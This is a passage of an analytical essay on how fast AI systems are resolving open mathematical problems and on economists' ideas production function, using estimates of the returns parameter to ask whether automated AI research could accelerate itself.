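The figure of 17 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's October release. All 68 conjectures were open in August. If mathematicians resolved 1 per cent a year, the expected number resolved by the end of October would be about 0.1.

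The count of 17 is not a score in the benchmark's own terms, because nobody knows how many people tried to settle these conjectures or what they spent. But Bloom fixed the list before the results came in, and did not choose the conjectures for being easy for AI. This avoids the worst bias of company announcements, where the company picks the problems after seeing which ones it has solved.

### Six years in one pass

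OpenAI's October release is the largest of these sets. The model fully solved 5.9 per cent of about 4,000 problems, a share that mathematicians would take six years to resolve at 1 per cent a year. The same share corresponds to ten years at Bergal's lower hazard rate of 0.6 per cent, and to three years at the 2 per cent rate of Green's list. Including solutions of special cases raises the share to 8.4 per cent, or nearly nine years at 1 per cent a year. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14, too few to affect these estimates much.

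The comparison is loose because the hazard rate comes from famous conjectures on Wikipedia, whereas OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems itself. The choice of problems can greatly affect the success rate. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent, about five times the share of the 4,000 on which the model obtained any result. The solved problems included 90 from a list of 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model obtained results on 18 per cent of them, twice its average. The release therefore does not appear to consist mainly of problems of little interest, although the AI rankings may favour problems that are easy to state.

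Unlike new conjectures, these are also problems that people had already failed to solve. Those still open after decades are mostly hard, and on such problems 5.9 per cent would be worth more than six years. For obscure problems, the rate may be low because nobody was trying. A determined mathematician might then have solved many of them quickly, and the six years would mostly reflect how little people had worked on them.

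More importantly, 5.9 per cent is the share the model solved in one pass through the problems, not an annual rate. If OpenAI ran the same model on the remaining 94 per cent, it would probably solve a smaller share. If a better model appears every year and solves another 5.9 per cent, the combined hazard rate for people and AI would be about 7 per cent, seven times the old rate. If no better model appears, mathematics will have gained six years of progress at once and will then return to its former pace. One release is not enough evidence to tell which will happen.

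The figure shows that a few hours of computing per problem, applied uniformly, can resolve a share of open problems that would normally take mathematicians years. That would be hard to explain if every remaining problem needed decades of further theory first.

### Output per dollar

An AI system has no career or working year, so output per researcher loses its usual meaning. The nearest equivalents are the cost per resolved problem, including the cost of failed attempts, and the chance that one attempt succeeds.

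Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost the same, each full solution cost about 17 times as much, or $1,700 to $17,000. The first FrontierMath Erdős run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, or about $10,000 each. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

The best figures for human effort are guesses. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contributed each problem on its *FrontierMath* open problems page how long the person best placed to solve it would need, working full time, for a 50 per cent chance of success. The shortest estimate is one to four weeks and the longest is three to ten years. At $100 an hour, four weeks of work would cost $16,000 and ten years about $2 million. AI solutions at $1,700 to $17,000 are cheap by comparison, provided that the problems are similar.

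These guesses also help estimate the missing figure for effort per problem. If a problem has a half-life of ten years of full-time work by the best-placed person, the hazard rate is 6.9 per cent per year of that work, so a seventh of that person's time would give a rate of 1 per cent a year. For the easier problems, a few days a year would be more than enough to reach that rate. Contributors may be too optimistic, as people usually are about how long their work will take. But between 2 and 100 mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and the figures support Litt's suspicion that many problems stay open because hardly anyone has time for them.

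Average costs hide how quickly returns decline. Two tests let one compare a small budget with a large one:

| Test | Small budget | Large budget | Cost per problem, small budget | Cost of each extra problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, October | 7 of 10 for $36 | 9 of 10 for $1,888 | $5 | $926 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2 of 68 for $20,000 | 5 of 68 for $220,000 | $10,000 | $67,000 |

First Proof (2026), a non-profit, tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved without publishing the solutions. ProofCouncil, a program that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, spent 52 times as much as Astra answering directly and solved two more problems.

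For FrontierMath Erdős, the larger budget includes extra attempts by Epoch AI with Astra, which used more money per attempt and changes to the set-up. The results for individual problems are more informative than the total. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on the remaining 63.

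Altogether, Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 attempts, or 7 per cent. If the conjectures had been equally difficult for it, those successes would have been spread over about 13 of them, but Astra solved only five. Difficulty therefore varies greatly for this model, even among problems that one expert chose because they were hard. Repeated attempts help with the few conjectures at the limit of the model's ability but not with most of the others.

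The same data allow a crude test of Cotton-Barratt's Pareto rule, under which each doubling of effort resolves a fixed share of the remaining problems. Spending rose elevenfold, or about three and a half doublings, and the number of unsolved conjectures fell from 66 to 63. Each doubling therefore resolved about 1.3 per cent of those left, compared with the 7 or 8 per cent estimated earlier for human effort on famous conjectures. With only three extra solutions, the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. The estimate also comes from one model that had to write everything in Lean, which can be the harder part of the work. The AI solution of Erdős's unit distance problem, for example, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in a later formal version.

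Better models have made far more difference than bigger budgets. In the previous round of First Proof, OpenAI's model solved five of ten problems for $117. In October it solved seven of a new set for $36, so the cost per solution fell from $23 to $5. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), cost about $2,000 to run on the October problems and solved none. Spending eleven times as much on Astra added three solutions to the Erdős set, while results that OpenAI released from a newer model added many within weeks.

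Cost in dollars per resolution is a poor measure for comparing one year with the next. If it falls by three quarters, the systems may have improved, computing may have become cheaper, or the problems may have been easier. Isolating the effect of effort requires holding the model and the problems fixed, as Epoch AI nearly did.

### Whether AI takes the easiest problems first

Many people suspected in early 2026 that AI systems were solving the problems that mathematicians had not bothered with. METR mentions a family of theories known as apple-picking, in which AI systems are like a new picker who takes all the fruit within reach. If these theories were the whole explanation, the burst of proofs would soon end and would contain little of importance.

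The early evidence for this view was good. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. By the end of July, AI had also solved three of the 50 significant open problems in a separate Epoch AI collection, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *Understanding AI* described these three as on the less interesting side.

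But there were exceptions even then. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this question. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. Adamczewski and Bloom name two other solved Erdős problems that were famous in their fields and had been studied in numerous papers.

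The October release made the view much harder to defend. It contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute even slightly better approximations than the standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Another result, which a community of researchers had been trying to prove, shows that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory. A third answers a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most people expected.

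Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 per cent. Counterexamples can sometimes be found by trying many candidates, but most of the other results are general proofs. One of these, from October, shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined a proof of this that did not also prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. A simple count of resolutions includes both results, although the second made the first redundant for the zeta function. The October paper also covers a wider family of functions.

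"Easiest first" can still be true if it means easiest for the model. Astra's record fits that, with ten successes in ten attempts on two conjectures and none in 172 attempts on 63 others. But the order of difficulty for AI seems to match the human order only loosely. Bloom's 68 conjectures were the hardest and most interesting he could find, yet a quarter of them had been resolved within about two months, compared with 5.9 per cent of OpenAI's 4,000. The quarter includes everyone's attempts, so the gap is partly due to a difference in effort. The length of time a problem has defeated people is therefore a weak guide to whether an AI system will solve it.

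Rates measured on Erdős problems may be too high for mathematics as a whole. Most of these problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, and Quanta Magazine reports that these areas have been more accessible to language models than others. A hazard rate measured on determinants in 1850 would also have been too high for mathematics as a whole.

### Duplicated work and human readers

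AI systems, like human researchers, can crowd onto the same problems. Three groups almost simultaneously found very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture in probability theory, and two disclosed that AI had found theirs. After Alpöge posted Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model replicated it, and Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Litt concludes that the models, and the people using them, seem to be solving the same problems. If three companies each solve the same 200 problems, the duplication triples computing costs without adding any discoveries.

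AI also displaces people, much as the Soviet émigrés displaced some Americans. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he no longer sees any point. Total discovery therefore rises by less than the number of AI solutions. For now, the difference is small. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, people would have settled about 40 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems in a year. Even if everyone had stopped working on them for that year, the net gain would be about 194 instead of 234. The loss would grow if mathematicians also stopped sharing ideas. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss work in progress, because a model may be able to finish a proof once somebody has mentioned the key steps.

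AI has raised the productivity of mathematicians who use it by much less than the number of proofs suggests. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of about 50 per cent, although AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. This means that AI saves a third of the time per result. The other two thirds go on steps that even an instant proof would not shorten, such as thinking of theorems worth proving, reorganising the argument and understanding it.

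Understanding proofs is now the slow part of mathematical discovery. The day after the October release, it seemed to Aaronson that people had understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help, with claims scattered throughout the paper and citations that were often irrelevant. Even checking correctness takes time without a complete Lean proof, which 58 per cent of the October results lacked. First Proof needed thirty experts for two days to grade at most fifty solutions, to problems that people had solved in twelve pages or fewer. At that pace, one person would need about 450 working days to check the 372 October results, and the paper on the zeros of the zeta function alone is 199 pages long.

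## Putting the measured rate into a model of returns to research

Economists describe the link between researchers and discoveries with an equation called an ideas production function. It has one exponent for crowding and another for growing difficulty, and their ratio indicates whether progress would speed up by itself once AI systems did the research. The measurements from mathematics can be put into this equation, but economists measure productivity as percentage growth, so a profession whose members keep making discoveries at a constant rate appears to be in steep decline.

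### The ideas production function

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this form of the equation:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of knowledge or technology, such as the number of solved problems or the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how much researchers add to it in a year. E is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. Doubling the number of researchers doubles what they add in a year if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, as under the square-root rule. The evidence on Soviet émigrés was too imprecise to exclude any value from 0 to 1.

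The exponent β (beta) describes how discovery gets harder as the level rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of researchers stays fixed while the level doubles, the effects are:

| β | Amount added per year | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | Rises by 41% | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Stays the same | Halves |
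| 2 | Halves | Falls by three quarters |

At a β of 0.5, existing knowledge helps researchers to add more each year, but not enough to keep up the percentage growth.

Now suppose that effort grows at a steady rate for a long time. If A^β grows faster than E^λ, the growth rate of A falls, and if A^β grows more slowly, the growth rate rises. Growth therefore settles where the two keep pace, which happens when β times the growth of A equals λ times the growth of effort. This gives

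growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of effort

The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns parameter, r. If effort rises by 1 per cent and stays there, the level will eventually be r per cent higher than it would have been.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

When people do the research, effort grows only as fast as employers can hire them. AI researchers could increase their own number by improving the software they run on. If A is the efficiency of AI software, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is greater than 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, it stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

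*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. There are then two AI researchers on the same hardware, who write two papers a month. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings need:

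| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Discovery gets harder in all three rows. In the last row, the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If this continued, infinitely many doublings would fit within eight months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, reaching zero when the software is as good as physics allows on fixed hardware, but nobody knows how far away that limit is.

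### Eighteen times as many chip researchers

The best-known study of research productivity is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who wrote about the burden of knowledge.) They define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage growth of A ÷ number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that this ratio is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. In the equation above, this means β is 0. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

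Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe their method in detail in the 2017 working version of their paper. They divide research spending by the average income of male graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. A less able researcher on a lower salary therefore counts for less, and equipment counts as the researchers it could have paid for. They set λ to 1, which makes no correction for duplicated work, and point out that such a correction would change the size of a decline but not its direction.

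Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That growth rate, 35 per cent a year, hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, while research effort at some 40 makers of chips and chip-making equipment rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it about every ten years. The factor ranged from 8 to 26 depending on which firms' spending they included. With Intel alone it was 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

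In the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by a little under half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. The published paper, as its critics quote it, concludes that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same pace.

These declines reveal little about r. If a field grows at a constant rate, its research productivity halves whenever research effort doubles, however fast the field is growing. To find r, one has to divide the growth of the level by the growth of effort:

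| | Growth of the level per year | Growth of effort per year | Research productivity halves every | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 35% | 6.8% | 10 years | 5 |
| US income per person | 2% | 4.3% | 16 years | 0.5 |
| Crop yields | 1.5% | 4.5–7.9% | 9–15 years | 0.2–0.3 |

The crop figures come from an account of the study in the magazine Asterisk. The second row assumes steady growth, whereas the figure of 13 years also includes the slowdown in productivity growth. Chips and crops have similar halving times, yet r is at least 15 times higher for chips. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their returns are far above 1. However, research spending includes laboratories and machines, and Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only the number of people had grown.

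### Constant output that looks like decline

In the hypothetical profession described earlier, 1,000 mathematicians solve ten problems a year and their number grows by 2 per cent a year. If the rate per mathematician has always been the same, the total solved so far is 50 times the current year's ten, or 500.

| Year | Mathematicians | Solved so far | Solved this year | Solved per mathematician | Growth of solved stock | Growth per 1,000 mathematicians |
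|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.01 | 2% | 2% |
| 35 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 2% | 1% |
| 70 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.5% |

Output per mathematician never changes, but research productivity in Bloom's sense halves every 35 years. To keep it constant, the 2,000 mathematicians in year 35 would have to increase the stock of solved problems by 4 per cent, which means solving at least 40 problems that year. Each would need to be twice as productive as their predecessors, only because more problems had already been solved. In the ideas production function, this profession has λ and β both equal to 1, so r is 1.

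Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the level by a constant percentage, and admit that a more accurate title for their paper would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" This definition is reasonable for chips. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, gives the example of a design that needs 10 per cent fewer components per transistor. That design fits about 11 per cent more transistors on a chip, whether the chip held a thousand before or a billion.

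But they also imagine that each improvement adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Measured this way, the same data that showed an 18-fold fall in research productivity show a 64,000-fold rise.

Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom's team changed units between fields. For medicine, the team counted added years of life rather than percentage growth in life expectancy, because life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line. This is a fair criticism of the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. Choosing the unit in which past progress looks steady makes productivity appear to fall wherever the number of researchers has grown.

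A calculation by Benjamin Jones, quoted in *Scientific stagnation*, uses absolute gains in productivity instead of percentage growth. Between 1900 and 2000, American productivity rose about sixfold and the number of knowledge-producing workers about 19-fold, so the average worker was adding about a third as much to productivity in 2000 as in 1900. By Bloom's definition, the same figures imply a 19-fold fall in each worker's contribution, because the percentage growth rate was steady. The returns parameter is about 0.6 in either case, since it depends only on how fast productivity and the number of workers grew.

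The returns parameter r still depends on what A measures. If doubling the effort doubles the number of solved problems, it roughly quadruples the number of pairs of solved problems that somebody might combine, so r is 1 for problems and 2 for pairs. In the simple citation network described earlier, each doubling of the literature added half a bit to Kang's knowledge index. Two to the power of the index therefore grows by 41 per cent per doubling, so r is 0.5 if A measures that quantity. If A is the index itself, r falls towards zero as the literature grows.

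The threshold of 1 applies only if raising A raises research effort proportionally. The efficiency of AI software meets this condition when it determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but no measure of mathematical knowledge does.

### Values of r for mathematics

Even with a constant hazard rate, r for mathematics depends on how fast the open stock and the number of mathematicians grow. Yearly resolutions are then proportional to the open stock, so the solved stock eventually grows at the same rate as the open stock. Dividing this rate by the growth rate of the number of mathematicians gives r. If mathematicians work only on a fixed list, the solved stock stops growing once they have settled nearly everything, and r falls to zero even though the hazard rate never changed.

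Hisano and Sornette's growth rates for conjectures (2 per cent a year) and solutions (3.5 per cent), divided by the growth of world population or of Grossman's publishing authors, give four values:

| Growth of solved conjectures | Growth of researchers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% (world population) | 1.0 |
| 3.5% | 2% (world population) | 1.75 |
| 2% | 5.3% (publishing authors) | 0.4 |
| 3.5% | 5.3% (publishing authors) | 0.7 |

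The last two rows use the better count of researchers, so r is probably below 1 for famous conjectures. These values are rough because Grossman's growth rate covers only the 1950s to the 1990s, while the conjectures go back centuries. For papers, r is close to 1, because the number of papers and the number of authors both grew between seven- and eightfold from the 1950s to the 1990s.

### Whether steady growth needs an explanation

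The blogger Scott Alexander argues that nobody should find Bloom's results surprising, because constant growth from exponentially increasing effort is the normal pattern. He considers the alternative absurd. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the American growth rate would have gone from 2 per cent in 1930 to about 50 per cent today. Somebody who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Life expectancy at 65 would have been rising by ten years per decade by about 1955, and people would have stopped dying of old age.

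Alexander considers three explanations for the pattern: only a few geniuses matter, universities have got worse, or researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He prefers the last because similar patterns appear in fields as different as chemistry and marathon running, and over periods much longer than the history of modern universities.

The absurd examples are good evidence that β is greater than 0, but they don't show how much greater. In the ideas production function, exponentially growing effort leads to constant percentage growth for any positive β, and so for any r. Chips with an r of 5 and an economy with an r of 0.5 both show Alexander's pattern, as does the hypothetical profession in which every mathematician is as productive as ever. His examples also mix two patterns: incomes grew exponentially, while life expectancy grew in a straight line. A straight line means that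 r is falling, as it does under logarithmic returns. *Draft for comment*, an essay about the Bloom paper, also accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone implies stagnation.

Asterisk goes further and argues that ideas may not be getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues inferred the number of ideas from growth, but an invention contributes to growth only after firms sell it and customers adopt it. If plant breeders developed better seeds and farmers didn't buy them, crop yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

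The article relies mainly on a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked American firms' research spending to their patents. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the ratio varies so much that the increase may be due to chance. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar. Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, and the top 5 per cent by this measure include the telephone and the typewriter. The stock market, however, now values the average patent less. Asterisk concludes that the problem lies in markets, where less productive firms have been gaining ground on more productive ones.

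This seriously challenges the idea that inventors have become less productive, but it conflicts with Bloom's figures less than it seems. Patents per dollar, like problems per mathematician, measure output in levels. If both patents and spending double every 15 years, patents per dollar stay constant while research productivity in Bloom's sense halves. The two studies contradict each other only if each patent raises productivity by the same percentage as before. The text of a patent can show that later inventors built on it, but not how much it improved anything.

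Market failure can't explain a decline in mathematics in any case, because a proof counts as a resolution even if nobody ever uses it.

### The apple-picking model

All these calculations describe the state of knowledge with a single number. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that one number isn't enough when AI systems and people can solve different problems. Their model compares discoveries to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them but pick slowly. Robots pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples still on the tree is

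s × e^(−pX − qY) + (1 − s) × e^(−pX)

where s is the share of apples within the robots' reach, X is total spending on humans, Y is total spending on robots, and p and q are the rates at which a unit of spending on each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can.

Suppose there are 1,000 open problems and AI agents could in principle solve 600 of them. A unit of spending on humans solves about 1 per cent of all the remaining problems, and a unit of spending on agents solves about 10 per cent of the remaining problems that agents can solve. The first ten units spent on agents solve 379 problems, the next ten 140 and the ten after that 51. After 26 units, only 44 problems that agents can solve remain, along with the 400 they cannot. Another unit would then solve about 4.4 problems whether it was spent on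 agents (10 per cent of 44) or on humans (1 per cent of 444). From then on, money is better spent on humans.

If a second generation of agents then brings half of the hard problems within reach, the same thing happens again:

| Stage | Spending | Problems settled | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation of agents | 26 | 556 | 444 |
| Humans | 26 | 102 | 343 |
| Second generation of agents | 24 | 171 | 171 |
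| Humans | 26 | 39 | 132 |

Humans alone would have needed 81 units to reduce the list to 444 problems, so the first agents saved 55 units. But they didn't make people any faster. In both human stages, each unit of spending settles about 1 per cent of the remaining problems. AI adds one-time jumps in progress, one for each generation of AI models. In most other models of research, AI permanently multiplies research effort, so progress stays faster.

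Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao comparing AI tools in mathematics to machines that can jump two metres. They get over the lowest walls, but can't get over more until the models improve. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures fit this description, since repeated attempts brought few new solutions. The results OpenAI released in October, from a newer model, look like the next jump, but a much larger one than Tao expected. He had suggested that a big advance might get over only a few more walls.

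The model also explains why output per AI researcher can be misleading. Even if one agent matches one mathematician on a fresh list of problems, two agents may not match two mathematicians, because the second agent can solve only the problems the first is already solving. For the same reason, agents look less productive on a list other agents have already worked through, even if they are just as capable.

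The weakest assumption for mathematics is that the tree never changes. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that human discoveries can create new opportunities for agents, and that agents help people work faster. A proof of one conjecture often provides a tool for proving others, which would lower some of the high apples. Frequent releases of new AI models would make a series of small jumps look like smooth growth.

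AI systems can start a self-sustaining acceleration if their discoveries help build more capable systems. Suppose that every 100 discoveries raise the next generation's capability by one unit. If each added unit puts 120 new discoveries within reach, each generation improves by more than the last, but if it adds only 80, the improvements shrink. This resembles the threshold at r = 1, but it depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond the current systems' reach, which can differ from one level of capability to the next.

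### Estimates of r for AI software

Researchers estimate r for software by comparing how quickly algorithms improve with how quickly research effort grows. They usually measure improvement by how much less computing power it takes to train a system to a given level of performance. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI did this for three areas of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three areas, with wide ranges. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) looked instead at how much less computing power it takes to run a model, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

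| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Forethought | AI software, hardware growing | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought | AI software, hardware fixed | – | 0.5–2 |

Earlier work at Epoch AI, summarised by Forethought, gave central estimates from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses about 1.25. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same line of research and calls the evidence inconclusive, and it still seems to be.

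The measures of research effort are poor. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from computer vision and the work of people at AI companies who train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth after 2022. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 is a doubling, its computing grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85, while algorithms improved by about 1.1. If computing accounts for two thirds of research input, as they assume, total input grew by about 1.15 a year and r was about 0.96. They suspect that the true value is higher, because university research also contributes and has probably grown more slowly.

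A larger problem is that AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow while the hardware stayed the same. If only a third of research input can grow, λ and r shrink to a third. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and for computer vision from 1.3 to about 0.4. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their estimates below the threshold.

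That calculation assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If thinking can easily replace experiments, the usual threshold applies. If each is nearly useless without enough of the other, extra AI researchers soon add nothing. An explosion then requires a negative β, meaning that discoveries make further ones so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would set one off. The data fit easy replacement if small experiments are informative enough, but fit the bottleneck if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Forethought lists ways around the limit, such as more efficient experiments and improvements that need little computing, but concedes that the question is open.

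Even with a reliable value of r, we could not predict how quickly progress would accelerate, because that also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of 1.39. They calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster about 17 months after AI systems took over all the research, if nothing else held it back. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. With the same r, the same speedup would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if it were 0.5.

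Tadepalli separates two conditions that a single r combines. AI systems must become cheap enough to run in ever larger numbers, and must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The estimate of 1.07 is for the first condition, and the figure for the second is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the simulations leave out the computing needed for experiments. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, how fast running costs fall for a given level of performance. The apple-picking model omits this input because robots are plentiful in it.

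Other technologies could also strengthen the feedback. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent, and gives higher figures for better chip designs and for more chip factories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the money that a growing economy makes available for research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research combined with 5 per cent automation elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. Like the eight-month example, this result is a sign of acceleration, not a literal forecast.

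### What carries over from mathematics

Mathematicians rarely need experiments, so the limit that could cut r for software to a third mostly doesn't apply to them. AI mathematicians need computing power to think, but they don't have to train a large model to check a proof. Mathematics therefore gives some idea of what extra thinking can achieve by itself. If r is well below 1 even in mathematics, thinking alone is less likely to sustain rapid progress in fields that also need experiments. The rough values of 0.4 and 0.7 for famous conjectures suggest that r is low, but they depend on a list of problems that may have grown more slowly than mathematics as a whole.

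The feedback from knowledge to research effort is much weaker in mathematics than in AI software. Let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when the level of knowledge, A, rises by 1 per cent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(fλ − β), so progress accelerates by itself only if f × r is greater than 1. For the running efficiency of AI software, f is 1. For theorems it is close to 0, because doubling the number of solved problems doesn't double the number of mathematicians or the speed of computers. If f were 0.1, r would have to exceed 10 for progress to accelerate by itself.

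There are exceptions. AI systems spend much of their computing on multiplying matrices, so a faster method could make them cheaper to run. But improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent have been tiny since 1990, and the methods behind them have constant factors too large for practical use. Theorems also help mathematicians prove other theorems, but the exponent β already includes that effect.

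Mathematics can still progress much faster if effort grows for other reasons. If better software and more chips doubled the effort put into mathematics every year, the number of solved problems would eventually double every year with an r of 1, and about every two and a half years with an r of 0.4. This acceleration would come from the AI industry and would end if the industry stopped growing. A burst of AI proofs is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1 for software. It may only mean that a new generation of models can solve problems that earlier models couldn't.

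AI systems may also be less capable in other fields than their success in mathematics suggests. Chan and colleagues note that recent models have improved at mathematics and coding partly by attempting problems and learning from whether the attempts worked. A computer can check a proof or run a program within minutes. In biology, a similar check may take months in a laboratory, so training AI to do research and the research itself could both be much slower. AI research falls in between, because a small change to a program is quick to test, but a new way of training the largest models may take several months to test.

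## Forecasting proofs and AI-driven progress

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance that an open problem is resolved within t years is 1 − e^(−0.01t), which is 10 per cent for ten years and 39 per cent for fifty. This forecast assumes that the rate stays constant, which AI systems have made doubtful. The best-known forecast of this kind also contains a mistake unrelated to AI.

### P versus NP by 2024

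In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Using their rate of 1 per cent a year, Hisano and Sornette lowered this to 41 per cent and concluded that the earlier figure was somewhat optimistic but of the right order of magnitude.

The 41 per cent is the chance of a solution by 2024 counted from 1971, when Stephen Cook stated the problem. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance over those 53 years is 1 − e^(−0.53), or 0.41. But Hisano and Sornette were writing in 2012, when 41 of those years had already passed without a solution. The chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years was 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11 per cent. Counting problems gives the same answer. Of 100 problems stated in 1971, mathematicians would have settled about 34 by 2012 at this rate, and another seven or eight by 2024. P versus NP was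 one of the 66 still open in 2012, so its chance of a solution by 2024 was about 7.5 out of 66.

Hisano and Sornette write that they also allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians. That can't have affected the result, because a hazard rate that started at 1 per cent in 1971 and grew by 2 per cent a year would have given 61 per cent.

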